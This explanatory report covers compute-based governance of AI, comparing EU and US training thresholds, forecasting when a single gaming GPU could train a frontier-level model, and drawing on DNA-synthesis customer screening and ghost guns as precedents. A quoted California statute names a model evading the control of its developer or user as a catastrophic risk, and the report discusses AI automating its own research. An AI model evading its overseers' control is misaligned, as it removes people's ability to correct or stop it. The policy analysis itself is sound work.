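# Governing dangerous AI capabilities once training is affordable on desktop hardware

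## Why oversight of AI training depends on its cost

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power used to build it. Building one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in data centres that only a few companies can afford, so a government can find those companies, question them and, if necessary, stop them. The European Union and three US states now use the amount of computing behind a model to decide which developers must test it, report on it or submit to an audit. This approach works as long as dangerous models are also expensive to build. If a private individual could build one on a home computer, the present rules would lose most of what makes them enforceable, and governments would have to look for other kinds of control.

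### Training, running and copying a model

An AI model of this sort is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training produces these numbers. A program feeds the model vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet, and keeps adjusting the weights to bring the model's outputs a little closer to what the developer wants. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a piece of software. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and can also modify it with a short further round of training, called fine-tuning. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model loses that label once enough others overtake it.

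Compute is the amount of computation used in training or inference. Its usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers. A FLOP count measures the total work done, not its speed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak rate of a good data-centre chip from 2023, would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the US state laws. Ten thousand such chips would take about four months, and longer in practice, because no real training run keeps every chip busy all the time.

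Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work) to train and only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, but this point is little disputed. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer disk. Training is therefore the only stage at which someone has to own or rent a conspicuous amount of hardware.

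### Which capabilities count as dangerous

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists three ways a model could lead to such an incident. It could give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

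Of these, cyberattack is the least hypothetical. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The White House had firmly opposed regulation until then, but it briefly explored a government review of such models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. In June the White House settled for a voluntary scheme.

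Barnett adds automated AI research, a capability that the California definition leaves out. A model that can do the work of AI engineers could discover cheaper training methods just by running, without a large cluster, and so make its successors cheaper to train. Barnett counts as "catastrophically dangerous" any model that can cause catastrophic harm directly, any that can substantially help to build one that does, and any that somebody could modify into either. This definition is much broader than the statute's. A reader who rejects it will place the danger threshold at a later, more expensive model, and so expect home training to become dangerous later.

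### Why compute became the handle

A developer needs compute, data, algorithms (the methods that turn data into a model) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues compared these and found four properties that make compute the easiest to govern.

Large concentrations of computing hardware are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and tens of thousands of US households together use dozens of megawatts. The buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and their owners need permits and a power connection. Only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed worldwide in 2023.

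Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. Most developers rent chips from a cloud company, which can cut them off. Nobody can stop people from using a published method in this way. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Third, officials can measure computing power. They can count chips, look up their performance, and work out roughly what a cluster could train, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. Last, the supply chain is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

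On the same tests, Sastry and colleagues rate a trained model low for detectability and quantifiability. This is their main reason for not relying only on rules about use, as most product regulation does. Inspectors could not reliably find every computer running a copy, thieves could take the weights of a model that its developer never released, and some harms, such as a pathogen design, spread well beyond the place where the model produced them.

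The best-known case for compute governance has acknowledged limits. Someone could build a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who knows where the chips are still does not know what they are computing. It also recommends that governments deliberately exclude small-scale computing from the regime, largely to protect privacy. That would exempt the machines that would matter if training became cheap.

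### The thresholds now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a precedent by requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the same threshold appears in state law.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*), which classifies it as a model with systemic risk and imposes heavier duties. The Commission may also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers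 up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in final form in March, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) interprets the three statutes as an intentionally coordinated set, with Illinois adding the outside audit the other two lack. The Illinois dates below come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms the threshold and yearly audit in the Act as signed.

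| Law | Training compute | What it triggers | State of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic tier | 10²³ FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days; with revenue above $500 million, also a published safety framework and summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
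| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's duties, with a new oversight office | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's duties, incident reports within 72 hours; with revenue above $500 million, also a yearly independent audit | Disclosure filing from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |

These laws impose duties on training above a given size but don't prohibit it, and the duties apply to few developers. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes critics who fear that a fixed threshold encourages companies to stop just short of it.

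Political pressure has mostly been to raise the compute thresholds. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to spare their own firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. By April 2026, tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ and the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model to keep it at the frontier. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to follow the most advanced companies, but one who worries about a fixed level of danger would have to lower the threshold, because better methods reach that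 level with less compute every year.

Oversight also depends on why training gets cheaper. If better chips lower the cost of each FLOP, a person who trains a model at home with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is still a "frontier developer" under California's definition, but would be hard to find. If better methods produce the same capability with fewer FLOP, the home developer may never reach the threshold, in which case the US state laws do not apply. In the EU, the Commission could still designate the model if it knew the model existed.

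### The argument from falling cost

Barnett warns that compute-based governance would likely become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The argument has three premises.

1. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability keeps falling until one person can pay it.
2. Some fixed level is dangerous, and stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on.
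3. Controls that work on a few large sites do not carry over to millions of owners.

If all three hold, oversight through training ends. People who know the field dispute each of them.

The cost of training a model to a given capability is clearly falling, but how far it will fall is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is too wide for good forecasts, and a trend seen in industrial laboratories may not continue until training fits a household budget.

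Whether an old capability stays dangerous depends on what defenders have done in the meantime. A model that finds software flaws does less harm once a better model has found the same flaws and someone has fixed them. An equivalent defense against a pathogen seems harder, because vaccines and protective equipment take time to make and distribute however quickly a model designs them. The California statute partly reflects both views. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also found that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Governor Newsom went further when he vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

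SB 53 does not count the risk from information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. Under California law, then, a company cannot excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that last year's models gave the same help, even if such help has become common.

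Most of the practical disagreement is over the premise about controls. Sastry and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to detect which computers are running copies of a model, and a training job that fitted on one desktop machine would be about as hard to detect. But even if millions of people own capable chips, only a handful of factories may make them, so a rule could apply at the factory, through controls built into the chip, or at the point of sale. Barnett proposes that governments act before the chips spread, by limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards rented access in large data centres. Any such rule would come too late for machines already sold.

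This argument applies only to oversight that works by monitoring or limiting training. Laws against particular acts would remain, as would a society's means of withstanding those acts.

### Two precedents

Other technologies have already moved from a few suppliers to machines that users keep on site. One is the benchtop DNA synthesizer, which makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Biologists ordinarily order synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which make the sequence they request and ship it to them. Many of these companies check the order against lists of dangerous sequences (sequence screening) and check who the buyer is and whether the purchase has a legitimate purpose (customer screening). With a benchtop machine, no outside supplier fills the order. The manufacturer can screen the customer when it sells the device, but after that a check on each job has to be a device-level control,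 a feature of the machine that blocks, limits or reports certain work.

The other precedent is the 3D-printed gun, a firearm with some or all of its parts made by a printer that builds objects from a digital file. A new gun in the United States normally passes through a licensed manufacturer, who marks it with a serial number, and a licensed dealer, who runs a background check on the buyer. Someone who prints the main part at home deals with neither, and the result is a ghost gun, a privately made firearm without a serial number (others come from kits). The printer is a general-purpose machine, and the company that sells it usually doesn't know what its customers make. A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card resembles the printer more than the synthesizer in this respect, because nearly all owners buy it for something harmless.

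The comparison with DNA and guns is weakest when it comes to copying. DNA and guns are physical products. Each additional gun takes material and hours of printing, and police can seize it. A model can be copied for free, so one successful private training run could supply everyone. Suppose that a million people own a capable machine, and that one in 100,000 of them both wants to train and publish a dangerous model and gets past the controls. About ten people would do so, and if they act independently, the chance that nobody does is e⁻¹⁰, less than one in 20,000. The same failure rate among a million printer owners would add ten guns, if each person who got past the controls made one. A control that occasionally fails can still be worth having for guns, and in many cases for DNA, but even a very low failure rate may defeat a control on trained models.

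The precedents fit better before the weights exist. Chips are also physical products, far fewer factories make them than make 3D printers, and anyone who wants to train a model at home needs one.

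## When one person could afford frontier-level training

One gaming card can already run a capable model, but it is still far from being able to train a frontier model. How long that lasts depends on how quickly chips get cheaper and how quickly researchers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. Estimates of the rate for chips agree fairly well, but estimates for training methods differ about twentyfold, which is why forecasts range from a couple of years to more than a decade.

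### What has to become affordable

Individually affordable training means training a model to a stated level of capability on hardware that one private person can buy and keep at home. Estimating when this will be possible also requires a budget and a time limit. One top gaming card running for a year is a reasonable choice. Nvidia's RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI. The training also has to start from random weights, because starting from someone else's weights skips most of the expense. Running or fine-tuning a downloaded model, which people already do at home, therefore doesn't count.

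The forecast that a desktop computer will match today's best models in five years is also easy to confuse with the forecast that it will match the best models available by then. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the first could come true without the second. Cheaper training lets more people reach a given level of capability, which they call the access effect. But the same savings let a company with a large budget reach a higher level, which they call the performance effect.

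On current trends, the home trainer never catches up with the frontier. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The gap therefore widens more than threefold every year. One gaming card can do about 5×10²¹ FLOP in a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶, or 100,000 times as much. Five more years of the same trends would raise that to about 40 million times. A home trainer can hope to reach only a fixed level of capability that the frontier has already passed, and this matters for oversight only if that level is dangerous and is still dangerous when home trainers reach it.

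### How fast the cost falls

According to Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training a model to a given capability depends on how many operations a dollar buys, which is determined by the price and speed of chips, and how many operations the training needs, which is determined by the methods. If a dollar buys h times as many operations each year, and better methods reduce the operations needed by a factor of a each year, then the cost of that capability falls each year by a factor of g = a × h. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which makes g nearly 4.

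The hardware part is better known. Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year gives h ≈ 1.5, although price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as companies switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The estimate describes what companies pay for data-centre chips, and gaming cards may not improve at the same pace.

Improvement in methods is much harder to measure. Ho, who collected the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), thinks the evidence "looks pretty shoddy". The standard figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and several colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance fell almost threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on a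 common scale and finds faster rates. The fastest rates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett works. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 runs from the oldest of these estimates to the highest one drawn from MIRI's data.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed capability | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
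| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI, median across capability levels | 16× | none given |
| MIRI, weighted mean across capability levels | 60× | none given |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

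Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI's data run from 2023 to 2025 and include post-training, the later stages that make the model a useful product. Post-training improved a great deal in those years. It now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Ho cites an estimate that the first models trained this way to reason step by step improved on some tests about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

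For each level of capability, MIRI also fits a line through only the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. This measures how fast followers catch up with what the leaders have already done, which is the right measure for a home trainer. The result still depends on the averaging method. The median slope is 16×, and a mean with subjective weights is 60×.

Those data are sparse. In a table of models that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a capability score of 142.0 and an estimated training compute of 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scores 142.2 with 4.0×10²⁴ FLOP. That is an eightfold reduction in compute in three months, or about 4,000-fold a year, which is implausible. The two companies were simply using different methods at the same time. With only a handful of such pairs, a few unusual models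 can change an estimate a lot. The statistical approach is also flawed, because it treats all companies as equally efficient at any given date. Ho reports a criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of his own papers found.

Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Researchers who distilled the language model BERT kept 97 per cent of its abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Most estimates count only the small model's training, so the saving looks like the result of better methods, when a good part of it comes from work already done to train the larger model.

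More recent work has not settled on the high figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools several estimates and gives more weight to the long-run ones, in which the compute needed halves every eight or nine months. Including hardware improvements, g is about 4.

A private person can also train a model as good as one former frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that does this in three hours on eight data-centre chips, for $73. OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000. The price fell 600-fold in seven years, so g was only about 2.5. Byrnes, who admits having no experience training such models, tentatively divides the saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better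 data. A single gaming card with enough memory could do the same job in about five days.

### The 2024 forecast

In March 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, which contains a forecast that many later writers repeat. It projected that the cost of training a model to any given level would fall about a thousandfold within five years if current trends continued, which corresponds to g = 4. The forecast assumes that training methods double in efficiency every eight to nine months, which leaves about 50 per cent a year to come from better hardware. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) calculated that, at that rate, training a model equal to the best of 2024 would cost about as much in 2029 as a family car.

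Nearly three years later, the hardware half of the forecast has proved almost exactly right. The other half looks about right or somewhat low, depending on the estimate used. gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, allows a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about as much compute as training GPT-3, which was about 3×10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 took some 70 times as much, yet it scored 31 per cent on a hard science test where gpt-oss-20b scored 62. The forecast implied that the whole cost, including hardware, would fall about 28-fold in the two and a half years between GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b. The fall was therefore faster than forecast, at least on this test, though gpt-oss-20b may owe part of its score to larger models that helped produce its training data.

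Kembery's estimate, the price of a family car, is for computing time, which is usually cheapest to buy by renting chips in a data centre. Someone who rents chips leaves a name and a payment record with a cloud company. Training at home leaves neither, but it only becomes possible once the whole job fits on a machine the person owns.

### The years to wait

Let C be the number of FLOP a training run needs with current methods, and F the number one desktop card performs in a year. If the cost of the run falls by a factor of g each year, then t years from now it will cost what C/gᵗ FLOP cost today. The run fits on one card when C/gᵗ equals F, so

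years to wait = ln(C/F) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. With F = 5×10²¹, a run of that size is 4,000 times too big for the card. The wait is about 6 years at g = 4, 3.6 years at g = 10, and 2 years at g = 60.

An F of 5×10²¹ FLOP is plausible for one RTX 5090 running for a year. It requires an average of about 158 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090 has roughly a fifth of that rating, so it would have to run at 40 per cent of its rated speed all year, which is plausible for a well-tuned job. An error of a factor of two in F would move the answer by six months at g = 4 and by two months at g = 60. Somebody who bought ten cards and managed to use them all fully would gain about 20 months at g = 4 and a year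 at g = 10.

The right value of C for a frontier run of 2026 is uncertain because companies rarely publish it. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A commenter there pointed out that the largest of them probably used more. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of the year. At the lower end, Epoch AI estimates 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January. The column for g = 2.5 uses the rate at which GPT-2's training cost fell.

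| Run to match | C in FLOP | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 7.7 years | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| A run of GPT-4's size | 2×10²⁵ | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 12.6 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Guess for the largest models of 2026 | 1.3×10²⁷ | 13.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

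The wait depends more on the rate g than on the size of the target run. Choosing a run 65 times larger than GPT-4's adds three years at g = 4 but only one at g = 60, while lowering g from 60 to 4 triples the wait for any target. A run of GPT-4's size using current methods would produce a much better model than GPT-4. The wait for GPT-4 itself is counted from its release in March 2023.

If costs had fallen since then at the highest rate, 60-fold a year, one card could have trained a model as good as GPT-4 from scratch by the spring of 2025. Yet gpt-oss-20b, which appeared a few months later and stood out for its low cost, still took about 60 times the computation one card can do in a year. It is a better model than GPT-4, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that 60 is too high to be a sustained rate. A g between 4 and 10 is easier to defend, and it implies a wait of four to nine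 years for a frontier run of 2026.

None of these home training runs would come near a legal threshold. Six more years of hardware gains at the current pace would raise F to about 5.5×10²² FLOP, which is still below the lowest tier of the EU's AI Act and about 1/1,800 of the threshold in the US state laws. According to Anthropic, several frontier models of 2026 are already at or below that US threshold.

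### What the formula omits

The formula gives the date on which the run could start. The run then takes a year, whereas recent large runs in the industry last up to about 90 days. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* argues that about a year is the practical maximum while progress stays this fast. Anyone planning a longer run would finish sooner by waiting and then starting with a faster chip and newer methods.

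Memory may be a harder limit than speed. The largest models on Epoch AI's list of models that fit on one gaming card have about 33 billion weights, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a trillion. Training a model takes several times more memory than running it, because the program has to store extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Someone training at home could train a smaller model for longer, but would get less capability per FLOP.

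C also covers only a single successful run. CNAS estimated that the final training run of a frontier model in 2024 cost tens of millions of dollars, and that earlier runs and experiments brought the total to around $100 million. A latecomer can skip many of those experiments by copying published recipes. But someone with one card can make only one full attempt a year, while a company can try many variants at once.

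Reinforcement learning after pre-training makes C harder to estimate. OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5 than on its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Companies publish so little about the compute they use at this stage that nobody has a reliable trend for it. Epoch AI marks its own figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

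Training spread over many sites could bring the date forward by letting many owners of small machines pool their computing. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes this kind of training as a growing trend.

### Whether the savings reach small runs

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that better methods help large training runs more than small ones, whereas a constant g implies that they help both equally. In their small-scale experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3×10¹⁶. When they extended the trend to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain passed 20,000-fold.

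Two changes account for 88 per cent of that gain, counted on a logarithmic scale: the transformer, and a correction in 2022 to the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Both help more in larger runs. On this account, much of the apparent yearly progress in methods came from companies spending more each year and so getting more out of the same two ideas. A person whose budget stays at one card would get little of that progress.

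The evidence for this is still weak. The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion about 10²³ rests on extending the trend line over five more powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test post-training or measure the benefit of better data themselves. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate test on two sizes of small model. Improvements that work at any size together reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5×, while those that help in large runs did harm in the smaller one. Small runs therefore do benefit from new methods, but more slowly than large runs.

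Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how a method that cuts compute fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP might save only 10 per cent in one of 10²⁰. Davidson thinks this barely distorts the rates that AI companies measure, because they probably compare methods every few months at nearly the same scale. That may be true for the companies, but someone training a model at home would use much less compute, and such a method saves less in smaller runs.

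Suppose the cost of the GPT-4-sized run falls tenfold a year until it has dropped 200-fold, then falls 2.5-fold a year over the remaining factor of 20. The wait becomes 5.6 years instead of 3.6. The two rates are only an illustration, but any such slowdown pushes the date back.

A cap on large training runs could encourage the research that makes home training possible, unless it restricted that research as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large runs, but suggests that researchers who faced a lasting shortage of compute might develop methods that make ever better use of small ones, as university laboratories already do. A cap would create such a shortage.

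All these rates also come from years when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over more of it, g could rise well above its historical value. Ho leans towards thinking the need for large training runs would limit such an acceleration, but leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

A lack of data or skill may still stop someone who can afford the compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that training at scale is a difficult engineering job and that access to hardware doesn't guarantee a capable model. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, including material they pay experts to write, and a private person can't afford to do the same. But public datasets have also improved. Byrnes estimates that better data did more than any other factor to make GPT-2 cheap to train, and that data came from a collection anyone can download. Lack of skill is probably the smaller obstacle,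 since published code already covers much of the work and AI models can help with the rest.

### Copies arrive first

A person can run a capable model at home without training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that run on a single gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

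Larger open-weight models trail the best closed models by less, but they need more than one card. On Epoch AI's combined index, they were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports wider gaps in newer results on single skills, with a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tailor training to questions they have never seen.

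Even ten months is far less than the four to nine years that a home training run would take to catch up. Some downloadable models are already dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

So cheap training would change little as long as companies keep publishing the weights of strong models. It would matter if they stopped, by choice or because governments made them, and nobody stole the weights. In that case the slower rates in the table are more relevant, because the fastest estimates include models that learned from the output of stronger ones, and a home trainer would have fewer strong models to learn from.

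## Screening the customer

Anyone who wants to train a model at home first has to buy a machine, and the sale is usually the last time a company deals with that person. Customer screening is a seller's check, at the point of sale, on the buyer's identity and purpose. Governments have used it to control guns and AI chips, and DNA companies have used it to control who receives their products.

Customer screening differs from order screening, in which a DNA company compares the requested sequence with a list of pathogens, whoever the buyer is. It also differs from licensing, in which a public authority decides in advance who may buy or own something and the seller only has to check the licence. Williams and Kane (2023), in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, considered licences for DNA buyers. These would spare company staff from searching by hand for evidence that each customer is genuine,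 but foreign customers might buy elsewhere rather than apply to the US government.

How much sellers ask about a customer varies by market. A licensed gun dealer in the United States sends the buyer's details to a background-check system that looks for disqualifying records, such as a felony conviction, and nobody asks what the gun is for. A DNA synthesis company asks for the buyer's institution and, if the sequence is risky, the planned research. An exporter of AI chips has to consider the destination country, the customer and the intended use.

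### When a check on buyers can work

Such a check can keep a product from a determined buyer only if there are few sellers, all of them check, and the buyer can't get the product some other way, such as second-hand or from abroad. If the check is about the buyer's purpose, someone also has to be able to verify what the buyer says.

The number of sellers matters because a refused buyer can try again. Suppose each seller independently turns away a dangerous buyer with probability r. A buyer who tries n sellers fails only if all of them refuse, which has probability rⁿ. With r = 0.95, the buyer gets the product 23 per cent of the time with five sellers and 87 per cent of the time with forty. Sellers can reduce the buyer's chances by telling each other about refusals, but a buyer who finds a seller that never checks always succeeds.

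### How DNA companies came to check their buyers

In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any live virus. Virologists were not surprised, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). But the experiment changed the policy debate, because the virus's genetic sequence was public and the DNA came from commercial suppliers.

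A few companies were already checking orders. Blue Heron Biotech tried a program that compared them with the genomes of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates as severe threats. Checking customers was harder. Integrated DNA Technologies pointed out that the industry had no standard way to do it and that no regulation, apart from export controls, explained how to verify a customer's legitimacy.

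In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, delivered to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automated check, with no human review, against a preselected list that they would keep updating. This was faster and cheaper, but critics thought it less effective than what many firms already did, and the two companies had dropped the idea by September.

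That November, five firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promise to screen orders and customers. They collect each customer's institution and contact details and compare names with government lists. If a customer orders a regulated sequence, members verify the customer independently and ask about the intended use. Since 2017, members have promised to supply such sequences only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories.

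The US government's own rules came more slowly, and for most of this period they were only advice.

| Year | US document | Legal force | What sellers should find out about buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Health department guidance | Voluntary | Identity of every customer, and any warning signs of misuse |
| 2023 | Revised health department guidance | Voluntary | The same, plus evidence of a legitimate need from anyone ordering a sequence of concern; also covers makers of benchtop synthesizers |
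| 2024 | White House framework | Condition of federal research funding, due to apply from April 2025 | Legitimacy of anyone buying a sequence of concern or a benchtop synthesizer |

While drafting the 2010 guidance, officials considered and rejected a list of approved customers, which would have required companies to share their customer lists and someone to update the combined list constantly. Five years later, the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most companies were following the guidance voluntarily. It also suggested requiring researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that screen. Since those researchers are a large part of the US market, this would give companies a strong reason to comply without a law regulating them directly.

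The 2024 framework adopted that idea but relied on companies to declare their own compliance. Two agencies were supposed to develop standards and stress tests to check compliance, but neither had done so when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. The funding condition was due to apply from 26 April. On 5 May a new order told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the health department's official page (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The White House published its replacement in November 2026, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026).

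### How much of the DNA market checks

The usual estimate is that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make synthetic genes. The five founders gave that figure in their 2009 announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (Engineering Biology Research Consortium, 2022) still put the share at about 80 per cent when the IGSC had 23 members. By 2025 it had 40 members from 10 countries (Diggans, *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, 2025). The share could have stayed level while membership grew eightfold if the rest of the industry grew just as fast, but it seems more likely that people have been repeating an old number. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, admitted "We don't really know,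 to be honest" in Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*.

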